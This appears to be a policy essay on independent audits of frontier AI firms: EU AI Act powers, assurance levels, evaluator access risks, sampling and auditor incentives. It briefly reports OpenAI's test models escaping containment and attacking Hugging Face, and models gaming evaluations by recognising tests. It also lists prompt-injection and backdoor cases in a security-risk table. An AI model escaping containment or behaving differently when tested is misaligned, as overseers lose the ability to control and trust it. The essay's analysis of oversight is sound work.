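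Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

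In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

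After four months, the Commission had only asked these two companies questions, and its experts had presumably not yet used their power to examine the companies' models. The open letter criticizes the Act for resting its most demanding duties on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That criticism is fair, though four months is a short time to start a new kind of inspection.

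### The research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence under Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI's models were unreleased. If the exemption covers those tests, the Commission could not fine either company for how it ran them.

One answer is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The test arguably became a real-world one when the models reached Hugging Face, a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. But OpenAI hadn't planned a real-world test, and the Act doesn't specify what happens when a model turns a laboratory test into one.

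Another answer for the Commission is that using a model inside a company might count as putting it on the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines this question at length and concludes that it remains open. The Act's preamble gives the Commission some support. It excuses a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to write much of the code for its successor could fail that test.

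A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It is harder to claim for a model that employees also use for legal or personnel work, two of the internal uses that Pistillo mentions. The same is true of a model that the company means to sell, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did.

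The companies' argument is therefore strong for a model that nobody has used outside a test and weaker for one that the company uses for everyday work. The Commission says it will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the law would need updating if the exemption were read broadly.

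The exemption's scope matters to auditors because companies often use their best models internally before anyone else can see them. If the scope is broad, a company could keep a model from the Commission for as long as it described the work as testing, and outside evaluators would see the model only if the company agreed.

### Who may look, and who learns the result

The table compares the routes that the two laws and the Code create.

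| Route | Who may look | At what | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits | Data already visible on the service | Whatever the researchers publish |
| DSA, non-public data | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | Company data relevant to a systemic risk | The results, free of charge |
| DSA, yearly audit | A firm that the company pays | Data, premises and staff | The report, without confidential parts |
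| AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, models and source code, and probably weights | What the Commission chooses or is obliged to disclose |
| Code of Practice | Evaluators that the company chooses | Models, including versions with fewer safeguards | A summary at most |

The DSA informs the public better than the AI Act does. Under the DSA, vetted researchers choose their own questions and have to publish the answers, even if these embarrass the company and the regulator. Under the AI Act, the Commission chooses the questions, and the replies are confidential. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that a request for information is not a public disclosure of findings. The public knows what the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, but not what they answered.

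The AI Act allows a much closer look at the model. If ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous dieting advice, a vetted researcher might be able to measure how often it did so. The Commission could also demand OpenAI's pre-release test results and have its own experts repeat the tests. But a scientist who doubted the Commission's conclusion would have no right under the AI Act to see the same evidence.

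## Proposed levels of access for auditors

European law lets the Commission's experts examine an AI model, but it does not specify how much they must see before their conclusions can be trusted. Two groups of researchers addressed this question in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues graded audits by how much an auditor can establish without relying on the company's word. In May, the RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues, which Google helped fund, set out the risks of each kind of access and how to guard against them.

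### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can get every fact right and still mislead people about a company. The auditor may examine the company's safest model while staff use a riskier one. The company may change a filter or a system prompt after the audit. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together, as when somebody splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests in separate chats. Finally, the company may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store the weights exposed, and a thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

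Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company. Each higher level rules out more of these errors.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff, over weeks or a few months | The company's written statements, including how it trained the model | How the supplied versions behave in the auditor's tests | Yes, after early pilots |
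| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of logs and training data; incident and decision records; interviews across departments, over months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Whether the company ran the tests it reports and followed its own release rules | The researchers expected it by mid-2026, with better protection for secrets |
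| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; detailed computing records; continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Whether the company hid a major training run or made important false statements | Very difficult |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus checks on the computing hardware that would expose cheating | That nobody tampered with the chips before delivery or invented a new way to evade the checks | Whether the company complies even if it is trying hard to cheat | No |

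Suppose a company claims that it tested whether a model would help with biological weapons and released the model only after it passed. At AAL-1, the auditor runs separate tests on the version the company supplies and reads a signed statement about the company's tests. If the company never ran its tests, the auditor may not find out.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the release checklist and interviews the people who approved the release. This could reveal that a company ran five tests and reported only the best one, but not that it had a second model it never mentioned. An AAL-3 auditor looks for undisclosed models by comparing the computing power the company has with the amount its declared projects used. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company might also forge its computing records. Brundage and colleagues took this level from arms control and think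 it could one day help to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and negligence but will probably miss fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, so under their near-term plan the public would still have to trust companies not to lie.

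They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for the largest AI companies, but skilled people and the company's cooperation are harder to get than the money.

METR's recent work at Anthropic does not fit neatly into one level. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR's autumn assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal records. But METR studied how much AI was speeding up research, which reveals little about other matters, such as how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

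### Choosing what to open

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list more than 30 kinds of access. Some require deep access to the model, such as the ability to read its activations or fine-tune it. Others require only time and permission. An auditor can sit in on a meeting, talk informally with employees, or do a "walkthrough", which means following one piece of work from start to finish. For example, the auditor could learn a good deal about the company, without seeing the model's weights, by tracing a user's complaint about dangerous advice to find out who read it, who decided what to do and whether anyone fixed the fault.

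The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for the independence, access and transparency of an evaluation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the source code or the people who built the system. It also argues that existing schemes neglect whether a company's staff understand their own systems, which matters more as AI does more of the research.

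*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, where 1 means that the assessor had too little access to judge. A 1 at any stage makes the overall rating 1, so a company can't make up for closed training records with excellent test results. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

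### Security risks of outside access

Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and 39 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. They distinguish six types of access:

- questioning the model and reading its outputs
- reading or changing its internals, such as weights and activations
- seeing its settings, such as the system prompt
- seeing its training data and test results
- using the tools and outside systems connected to it
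- reaching the computers that run it

The study's matrix has eight rows because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and training data from test results. It compares the rows with seven security risks. The table gives the study's main example for each.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Somebody gets a working copy | OpenAI said DeepSeek may have trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's |
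| Capability reconstruction | Somebody learns enough about the methods to build a similar model | US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets |
| Model manipulation | Somebody alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor | Criminals used WormGPT, an open model that its creator said was fine-tuned on malware data |
| Safety bypass | Somebody gets around the safeguards | Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
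| Accidental exposure | Somebody releases sensitive material by mistake | Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights ended up on a file-sharing network |
| Stolen credentials | Somebody logs in as the evaluator | Hackers took access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy its customers' data |
| Lasting access | An account or folder stays open too long | An Anthropic contractor left a folder of training guidance open to anyone |

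Only the LLaMA leak began with access that a company had granted to outside researchers. The other cases show that these attacks and mistakes happen, but they give little indication of how often evaluators cause them. (The matrix also has a column for "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, which the study treats as an outcome of the other risks.)

A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings, which the researchers call indicative, therefore do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

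### Two cells of the matrix

The study rates questioning a model as a medium risk for model theft. An attacker can send a huge number of questions, record the answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Paying customers can do this too, so an evaluator's account adds to the risk mainly if it reveals more than a customer's does, such as raw reasoning, or has higher usage limits.

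The recommended safeguards against model theft include watermarks (hidden patterns in the outputs that help a company trace them), limits on use, logs of each session, background checks on staff and a duty to destroy data afterwards. If an evaluator has permission to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and the company finds two million questions about school subjects in the logs, it has good reason to close the account. But a usage limit set too low would stop evaluators from finding rare faults.

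For training data, the study rates the risk of capability reconstruction as high. A competitor that knew which sources a company used, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them could avoid much expensive trial and error. As safeguards, the study recommends approving access only for people who need it, dividing the material so that nobody sees the whole process, and building a narrow interface for each test. It also recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers to hide whether a particular record is in the data.

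Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company removed 500 papers on making viruses more infectious from its dataset. The auditor could submit the titles and receive only the number that remain, which would reveal almost nothing about how the company mixes its data. But if three papers remained, which could be enough to matter, the noise that differential privacy adds to the count might hide them. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about broad proportions better than searches for a few dangerous documents.

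Hurel and colleagues would have the company alone decide who needs to see the training data. That makes sense for security but lets the company restrict the audit. They consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access, yet their table of safeguards has no row for model manipulation. The closest measure, listed under jailbreaks, is to let evaluators fine-tune a model only in an isolated environment. If the company never releases the altered copy, the changes can't affect its users.

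### Inspecting without taking a copy

The simplest method is an on-site reading room, where auditors use the company's computers and cannot take files away. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets. AI companies already have similar arrangements. METR's team at Anthropic uses company hardware, and IT之家 reports that METR read thousands of logs on a company-supplied laptop when it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. One drawback is that the company controls the machine and may be able to see what the auditors look for. Another is that the auditors can remember what they read.

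A secure computing environment can protect both the company's model and the auditor's test. Some chips can seal off part of their memory, called a secure enclave, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The company loads its model, the auditor loads a test, and only the agreed results come out. The auditor never gets the model's weights, and the company can't train its next model on the test questions because it never sees them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined's PySyft software on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in public use. Brundage and colleagues think the method needs to become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

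Companies could also use AI to summarise confidential records. An auditor might learn from a summary that a model failed two of twelve safety tests and that a director approved its release anyway, but not how the company trained the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest such summaries but report no trial of them in an audit. A summary can omit important information, especially if the company supplies the software that writes it. To check for this, the auditor would need to compare a random sample of summaries with the originals, perhaps in a reading room.

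### Proof that the tested model is the released one

To prove that two models match, a company can run the tested model's weights through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight changes. The auditor keeps the fingerprint, and anyone who later has the weights can check them against it. A fingerprint would presumably have exposed the switch between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick before anyone compared their answers.

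For a model that stays on the company's servers, the fingerprint shows only that the company still has the tested file. To show that the file is also producing the answers users get, the company could use a secure chip that signs a statement of which weights it has loaded, though this requires trust in the chip. Or the company could attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which proves mathematically that the answer came from the model with the recorded fingerprint and reveals nothing else about the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computing power for practical use at scale.

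Auditors can already use an easier statistical check, which compares the tested model's answers with those an ordinary account gets from the public model. The stampr-AI project looks for changes in public models in a similar way. The results can provide evidence that two models are the same but can't prove it, and Brundage and colleagues note that little research has examined whether such checks can detect a new system prompt or filter. A fingerprint of the weights would miss those changes unless it also covered the settings.

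Even if the audited model is identical to the released one, it could recognise tests and behave better during them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem" in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Volkswagen's emissions software was the same in the laboratory and on the road, so a same-version rule would not have caught it.

### What a sample of outputs can show

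An auditor can read a sample of what the model has already written to users instead of staging a test. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of outputs and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Random outputs checked | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
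| 30,000 | 5% | 97% |
| 3,000,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

An auditor who finds no faults in *n* random outputs can be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3/*n*. A sample of 1,000 with no faults therefore rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. If a model writes 100 million answers a day, a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce 100,000 faulty answers a day.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. Some faults are so rare that even 30,000 outputs are far too few. OpenAI's expert found 24 copied passages in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and a random sample of 30,000 would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them.

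If the company picks the sample, these percentages no longer apply, because they assume that every output is equally likely to be selected. A dishonest company could remove all the faulty outputs, and the auditor would then miss the fault no matter how many of the others they read.

An honest company can also distort the result by the way it selects conversations. Suppose the model gives dangerous medical advice in 1,000 of 10 million conversations, a rate of 1 in 10,000. To protect privacy, the company removes conversations about health before drawing the sample, including 950 of those 1,000. The rate among the remaining conversations is about 1 in 200,000, so a sample of 30,000 has about an 86% chance of including no dangerous medical advice, up from 5%.

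To prevent this, the company should commit to the full list of conversations before the auditor chooses the random numbers used to select which ones to read. It could do this by giving the auditor a fingerprint of the list. The auditor also needs a way to check that the list is complete, such as comparing it with billing or computing records. Private conversations can stay on the list if the auditor reads them in a secure environment.

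### Trade secrets and scarce auditors

Companies worry that an auditor will leak their secrets or carry ideas from one client to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies can vet auditors, divide sensitive material among them and make them legally liable for breaches. Under their proposal, the company's board would get the full report and the public would get a summary, which the auditor would have to certify as fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. This arrangement would improve on the terms under which Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. But it depends on an arbitrator whom both sides accept, and nobody has appointed one.

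A shortage of auditors may be harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one". Stan lists six companies that have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and they may be competing for the same people.

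A bill in Massachusetts gives an idea of the workload. It would require each company to undergo a compliance audit every year and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months, or roughly four reviews a year. Six companies would need 24 reviews a year. If each took 28 person-weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, about 15 people could do them all. But METR studied only one subject. If full reviews took ten times as much work, the 24 would occupy about 150 people, a large share of the existing workforce.

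Nat Purser of AVERI, the nonprofit institute that Brundage leads, told Irwin that the challenge was not "insurmountable" but would take a concerted effort. Brundage and colleagues propose to accredit auditors, train academics and let specialists work under a lead auditor. Large firms are also entering the field. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. These steps could increase the number of auditors fairly quickly, but they would not solve the problem Krywko raises in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

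### Audits as a formality

Rules can make audits worse if auditors merely tick boxes. But without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones, as a commercial auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). That auditor's business could benefit from stricter rules, but the argument is sound, because a company that only needs to announce that it has an auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

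Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of firms that did poor work. It would set fixed goals for audits but let the methods change, because standards usually take years to update and AI can change within months. This convincingly answers both problems, but creating such a body would probably require legislation.

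### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and compare it to the "rubber stamping" they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They would ban fees that depend on the audit's result, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and keep auditing separate from consulting. They also want auditors to avoid relying on one client for much of their income.

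Other industries often limit the share of an audit firm's annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them equal fees, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other kinds of clients.

Brundage and colleagues would prefer that audited companies stop paying their auditors directly. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if an auditor overlooks a serious risk. Regulators could also pay from a common fund, or the industry could pay through a levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well each works, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

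Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company (an AI insurer) and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives. AVERI's leader makes a reasonable case for letting insurers pay, but readers should know that an insurer helps fund AVERI.

METR avoids the payment problem by taking no fee from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. METR has still publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which counts against the harshest version of the charge. Gyges also objects that METR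 has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will.

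## What the cases share, where they differ, and what would make AI companies comply

The table compares what the holder of restricted material gives up in each case and what it gets from the gatekeeper.

| Case | Gatekeeper | What the holder gains | What the inspector sees | Same version guaranteed? | Who controls publication | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Click Free | Google | Full visibility in search | Whole articles | Yes, up to the daily limit | Google, through its search results | Less search traffic |
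| Google's AI answers under the UK rule | Google, within the CMA's limits | Visits from AI answers | Pages the publisher has not withheld | Not at issue | Google, which must credit the source | Loss of those visits, with no penalty in ordinary results |
| Arena | Arena | A public rank | Answers to visitors' prompts | By written promise, for models ranked before release | Arena, but companies can withdraw private variants | No rank |
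| Agreements with evaluators | None | Expert testing and credibility | Selected models, records and staff | Depends on the agreement | The evaluator, after the company's cuts | Criticism |
| White House accord | US government, informally | Official favour | Whatever the company and auditor agree | No | Not specified | No set penalty |
| Training data summaries | EU and California | Compliance with the law | The company's own account | No | The company | Fines or a lawsuit |
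| New York copyright case | The court | A chance to defend itself | Training data and 20 million chats | The chats record real use | The court, with much under seal | Court penalties |
| DSA access for vetted researchers | EU regulators | Freedom from fines | Data about a live service | The data records real use | The researchers | Fines |
| AI Act | European Commission | Access to the EU market | Documents, models and source code | Not expressly | The Commission | Fines, and perhaps withdrawal from the market |

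First Click Free combined complete access to an article, a real penalty for refusing, and a result that anyone could check. It could do this because articles are meant to be read, so letting strangers read one might lose the publisher a sale but put nobody in danger.

None of the AI cases does all of this. Anthropic gave METR deep access, but voluntarily, and most of what was uncovered in the New York case is secret. Vetted researchers in Europe must publish their results, but they study a service, not the inside of a model. The European Commission comes closest in principle, because it can demand deep access and punish a refusal, but it decides how much the public learns.

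Same-version rules have worked best where outsiders could check compliance without asking permission, as readers did with newspapers and programmers did with Llama 4 Maverick. Where only the company can supply both versions, as with Anthropic's August risk report, outsiders depend on the company's goodwill.

Gatekeepers also tend to be lenient with companies they need, as Google was with large newspapers. A government whose armed forces rely on one company's model could be lenient with that company for the same reason.

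### Where the analogy is weakest

Google benefited directly from the access it demanded. Each article a publisher opened made Google's search engine more useful, so the company had its own reasons to crawl pages, check them and drop sites that cheated. An auditor can't penalize an AI company this way, so someone else has to threaten the penalty, and that party must care about the auditor's findings, understand them and be willing to act on them.

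A model is also much harder to check than an article. An inspector can read an 800-word article in a few minutes, and software can compare two copies instantly. But if a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for an auditor to try them all. So even if the public gets the model the auditor tested, as a same-version rule requires, the audit can't establish how that model will respond to a prompt nobody tried.

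A leaked article loses the publisher a sale or two and is soon old news, but leaked model weights keep working, and their owner can't recall the copies. The leak may also harm people with no connection to the company or the auditor, for instance if a criminal removes the model's safeguards and uses it for cyberattacks. An AI company therefore can't open its weights to everyone, the way publishers opened articles to anyone who arrived from Google. If only a few auditors have access, few others can notice when one of them misses something.

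The most damaging difference is that an AI company can profit from a model it never releases. An article that nobody reads earns a publisher nothing, but an unreleased model can write code and help to build its successor. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't prioritize outside release. A condition on release would not affect them, and it might encourage other companies to keep their best models internal for longer. To reach these models, a gatekeeper would have to control something the company needs whether or not it releases them, such as money, computing power or permission to sell its other products.

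An audit doesn't cost an AI company sales in the way First Click Free could cost a publisher subscriptions, when readers used free articles instead of subscribing. The main risks to the AI company are leaks and bad findings.

### When an AI company would comply

A publisher had reason to comply while its extra visibility was worth more than the revenue it lost. An AI company that cares only about money has reason to admit an auditor if

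*qV* > *C* + *pL* + *rB*

Here *V* is the profit that the gatekeeper could take away, and *q* is the chance that it would really do so if the company refused. *C* is the cost of the audit, including staff time. *L* is the cost of a leak, and *p* is the extra chance of one that the audit creates. *B* is the cost of a bad finding, such as a delayed release, and *r* is the chance of one. (An audit may also save money by finding a fault before it does damage, which would add to the left-hand side.)

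The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company's government contracts will bring in $200 million of profit, and there is a 50% chance that the government would cancel them if the company turned the auditor away. The audit costs $5 million. Inspection on the company's premises adds a 0.5% chance of a leak that would cost $10 billion, and there is a 10% chance of a finding that would cost $300 million. The first row of the table shows this case, and each other row changes one assumption.

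| Situation (invented figures, in $ millions) | Expected loss from refusing | Audit | Expected leak cost | Expected cost of bad findings | Total cost of access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the company's premises | 100 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 85 | Comply |
| Government has only a 20% chance of acting | 40 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 85 | Refuse |
| Sealed computer system cuts the leak risk to 0.1% | 100 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 45 | Comply |
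| Auditor takes a copy of the weights, raising the leak risk to 2% | 100 | 5 | 200 | 30 | 235 | Refuse |
| Company knows a bad finding is likely (60%) | 100 | 5 | 50 | 180 | 235 | Refuse |

In the first case, the company complies if it sees at least a 42.5% chance of losing the contracts (85 ÷ 200). With the sealed system, a 22.5% chance is enough. Better security can therefore partly substitute for a tougher gatekeeper, which is a good reason to fund it.

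In the last row, a company that expects a bad finding would refuse the audit even if it were certain to lose the contracts, because accepting would cost it $235 million and losing the contracts would cost $200 million. The companies that most need an audit therefore have the most reason to avoid one, so a modest incentive will mainly attract those with little to hide.

The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If a leak would cost the public $100 billion, a 0.5% chance of one adds an expected cost of $500 million that the company has no financial reason to count. A gatekeeper with enough leverage could therefore push a company into an inspection that is too risky for everyone else. The gatekeeper should ask only for the access needed to answer the audit's questions.

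### Silence as bad news

An influential economic theory suggests that companies might disclose their safety records without a gatekeeper. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in separate papers in 1981. If buyers treat silence as a sign of bad news, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose its record.

Suppose five AI companies have safety grades from 1 to 5, and each knows only its own. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 3. The companies with grades 4 and 5 do better by revealing them. Customers now assume that a silent company has a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the company with a 3 reveals its grade too. The average among the silent companies falls to 1.5, and the company with a 2 reveals its grade. Only the company with a 1 has nothing to gain by revealing its grade, and customers can infer it from the company's silence.

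This works only under strict assumptions. Customers must know that the companies have the information, notice who is silent and draw the harshest reasonable conclusion. Companies may stay silent but must not be able to lie. Disclosure must also have no downside for the company. If revealing a grade hurts a company as much as losing 1.2 grade points, the companies with a 5 and a 4 still reveal theirs. But the company with a 3 would be left with 1.8, which is worse than the 2 that customers assume when it says nothing, so it stays silent along with the two companies below it.

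Evidence from other markets shows that people are often not suspicious enough when sellers withhold information. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Makers of low-fat dressings had labelled them voluntarily, while most fattier dressings had no label. When the law required labels on all dressings, the fattiest ones lost market share. Shoppers had apparently not assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings.

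In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory directly with a laboratory game. One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it, and the other guessed it. The first players revealed good numbers and hid poor ones. Many of the guessers assumed the hidden numbers were better than they were, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. An AI company's customers rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn what the company left out.

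Most of the theory's assumptions fail for AI safety. Outsiders often don't know which tests a company ran, and without an auditor they can't tell whether its published results are true. Disclosure also has drawbacks, because it can help competitors and attackers. Competition had some of the predicted effect when Sam Altman matched Anthropic's promise of access for evaluators, but OpenAI kept its customers after delivering less.

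An auditor and a gatekeeper could each supply a condition the theory needs. The auditor makes a company's claims verifiable. The gatekeeper can make it a policy to treat silence as bad news, for example by refusing to buy any unaudited model, even if most customers never notice that the audit is missing.

### Governments

The EU has the strongest actual requirement, because the AI Act lets the Commission examine models from companies that want to sell there. The EU's main weakness as a gatekeeper is the Act's exemption for research, which may keep the Commission from examining unreleased models.

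The United States has no comparable federal condition on selling a frontier model. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Donald Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Rivals have a motive to find faults, as Cohere's researchers showed with Arena, but no AI company will willingly open its trade secrets to a competitor, and competitors can't stop each other from selling models.

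The chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, says the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair because the companies' commitments set no standard for an auditor to meet, though stricter rules could bring Schellman business.

Some companies may want a compulsory rule. In November, Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*. A company that already pays for audits, and expects to pass them, could gain from a law that makes its rivals pay for them too.

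Governments could also offer companies protection from lawsuits if they accept audits. This would resemble Google's bargain, with legal protection in place of visibility. Brundage and colleagues are cautious about such proposals, warning that a broad legal shield in return for a shallow audit would make things worse, because it would remove a reason to be careful while revealing little about the risks.

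### Government buyers

A government can set conditions as a customer without passing a law. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying, did so with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product built on a large language model that will handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

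The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may stop using the model at any time. The supplier must report within seven days any material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The clause also contains a kind of same-version rule. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026) explains that the government can test the system as its own staff use it, instead of a version set up for a demonstration. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, a draft from June let the government test without warning and without revealing its questions beforehand. Surprise tests would resemble Google's second visits, when its software posed as an ordinary reader.

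A government buyer is the candidate most like Google. It inspects the product, benefits directly from what it learns and can stop buying. But these tests mostly give it black-box access. The clause doesn't require an independent auditor, and its tests cover the product the government bought, not a stronger model the supplier uses internally.

Some of the duties are also weak. Before replacing a model, a supplier must make only "reasonable efforts" to let the government try the new one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is minor. A supplier that resells another company's model may have less control over the timing.

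The test for ideological content shows another danger, that a government could use its buying power to push a model's answers towards its own politics and call this quality control. GSA dropped a ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" after objections to earlier drafts, but it still decides what else to test for.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and require an audit at a stated AI Assurance Level before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. No government appears to have done this yet.

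### Insurers

An insurer can charge more for, or refuse to cover, a company that won't allow an inspection. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built a business on this idea. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires independent audits in which auditors try to make AI agents fail, leak data or act dangerously, and the price of insurance depends on how safe the agent is. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags, according to Fortune (2025).

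ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by the standard. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Here a company exchanges access for something it wants, but the exchange covers voice agents that customers use, not the development of a frontier model. AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. That gives it a reason to certify generously, though it would lose money if a certified agent caused harm.

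No insurer appears to have made inspection of a frontier model a condition of covering its developer, and many are moving away from covering AI altogether. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general liability and professional insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the US government to help build a market for AI insurance. In the short run, exclusions might help auditing, because a business without cover has to turn to specialist insurers, which can set conditions.

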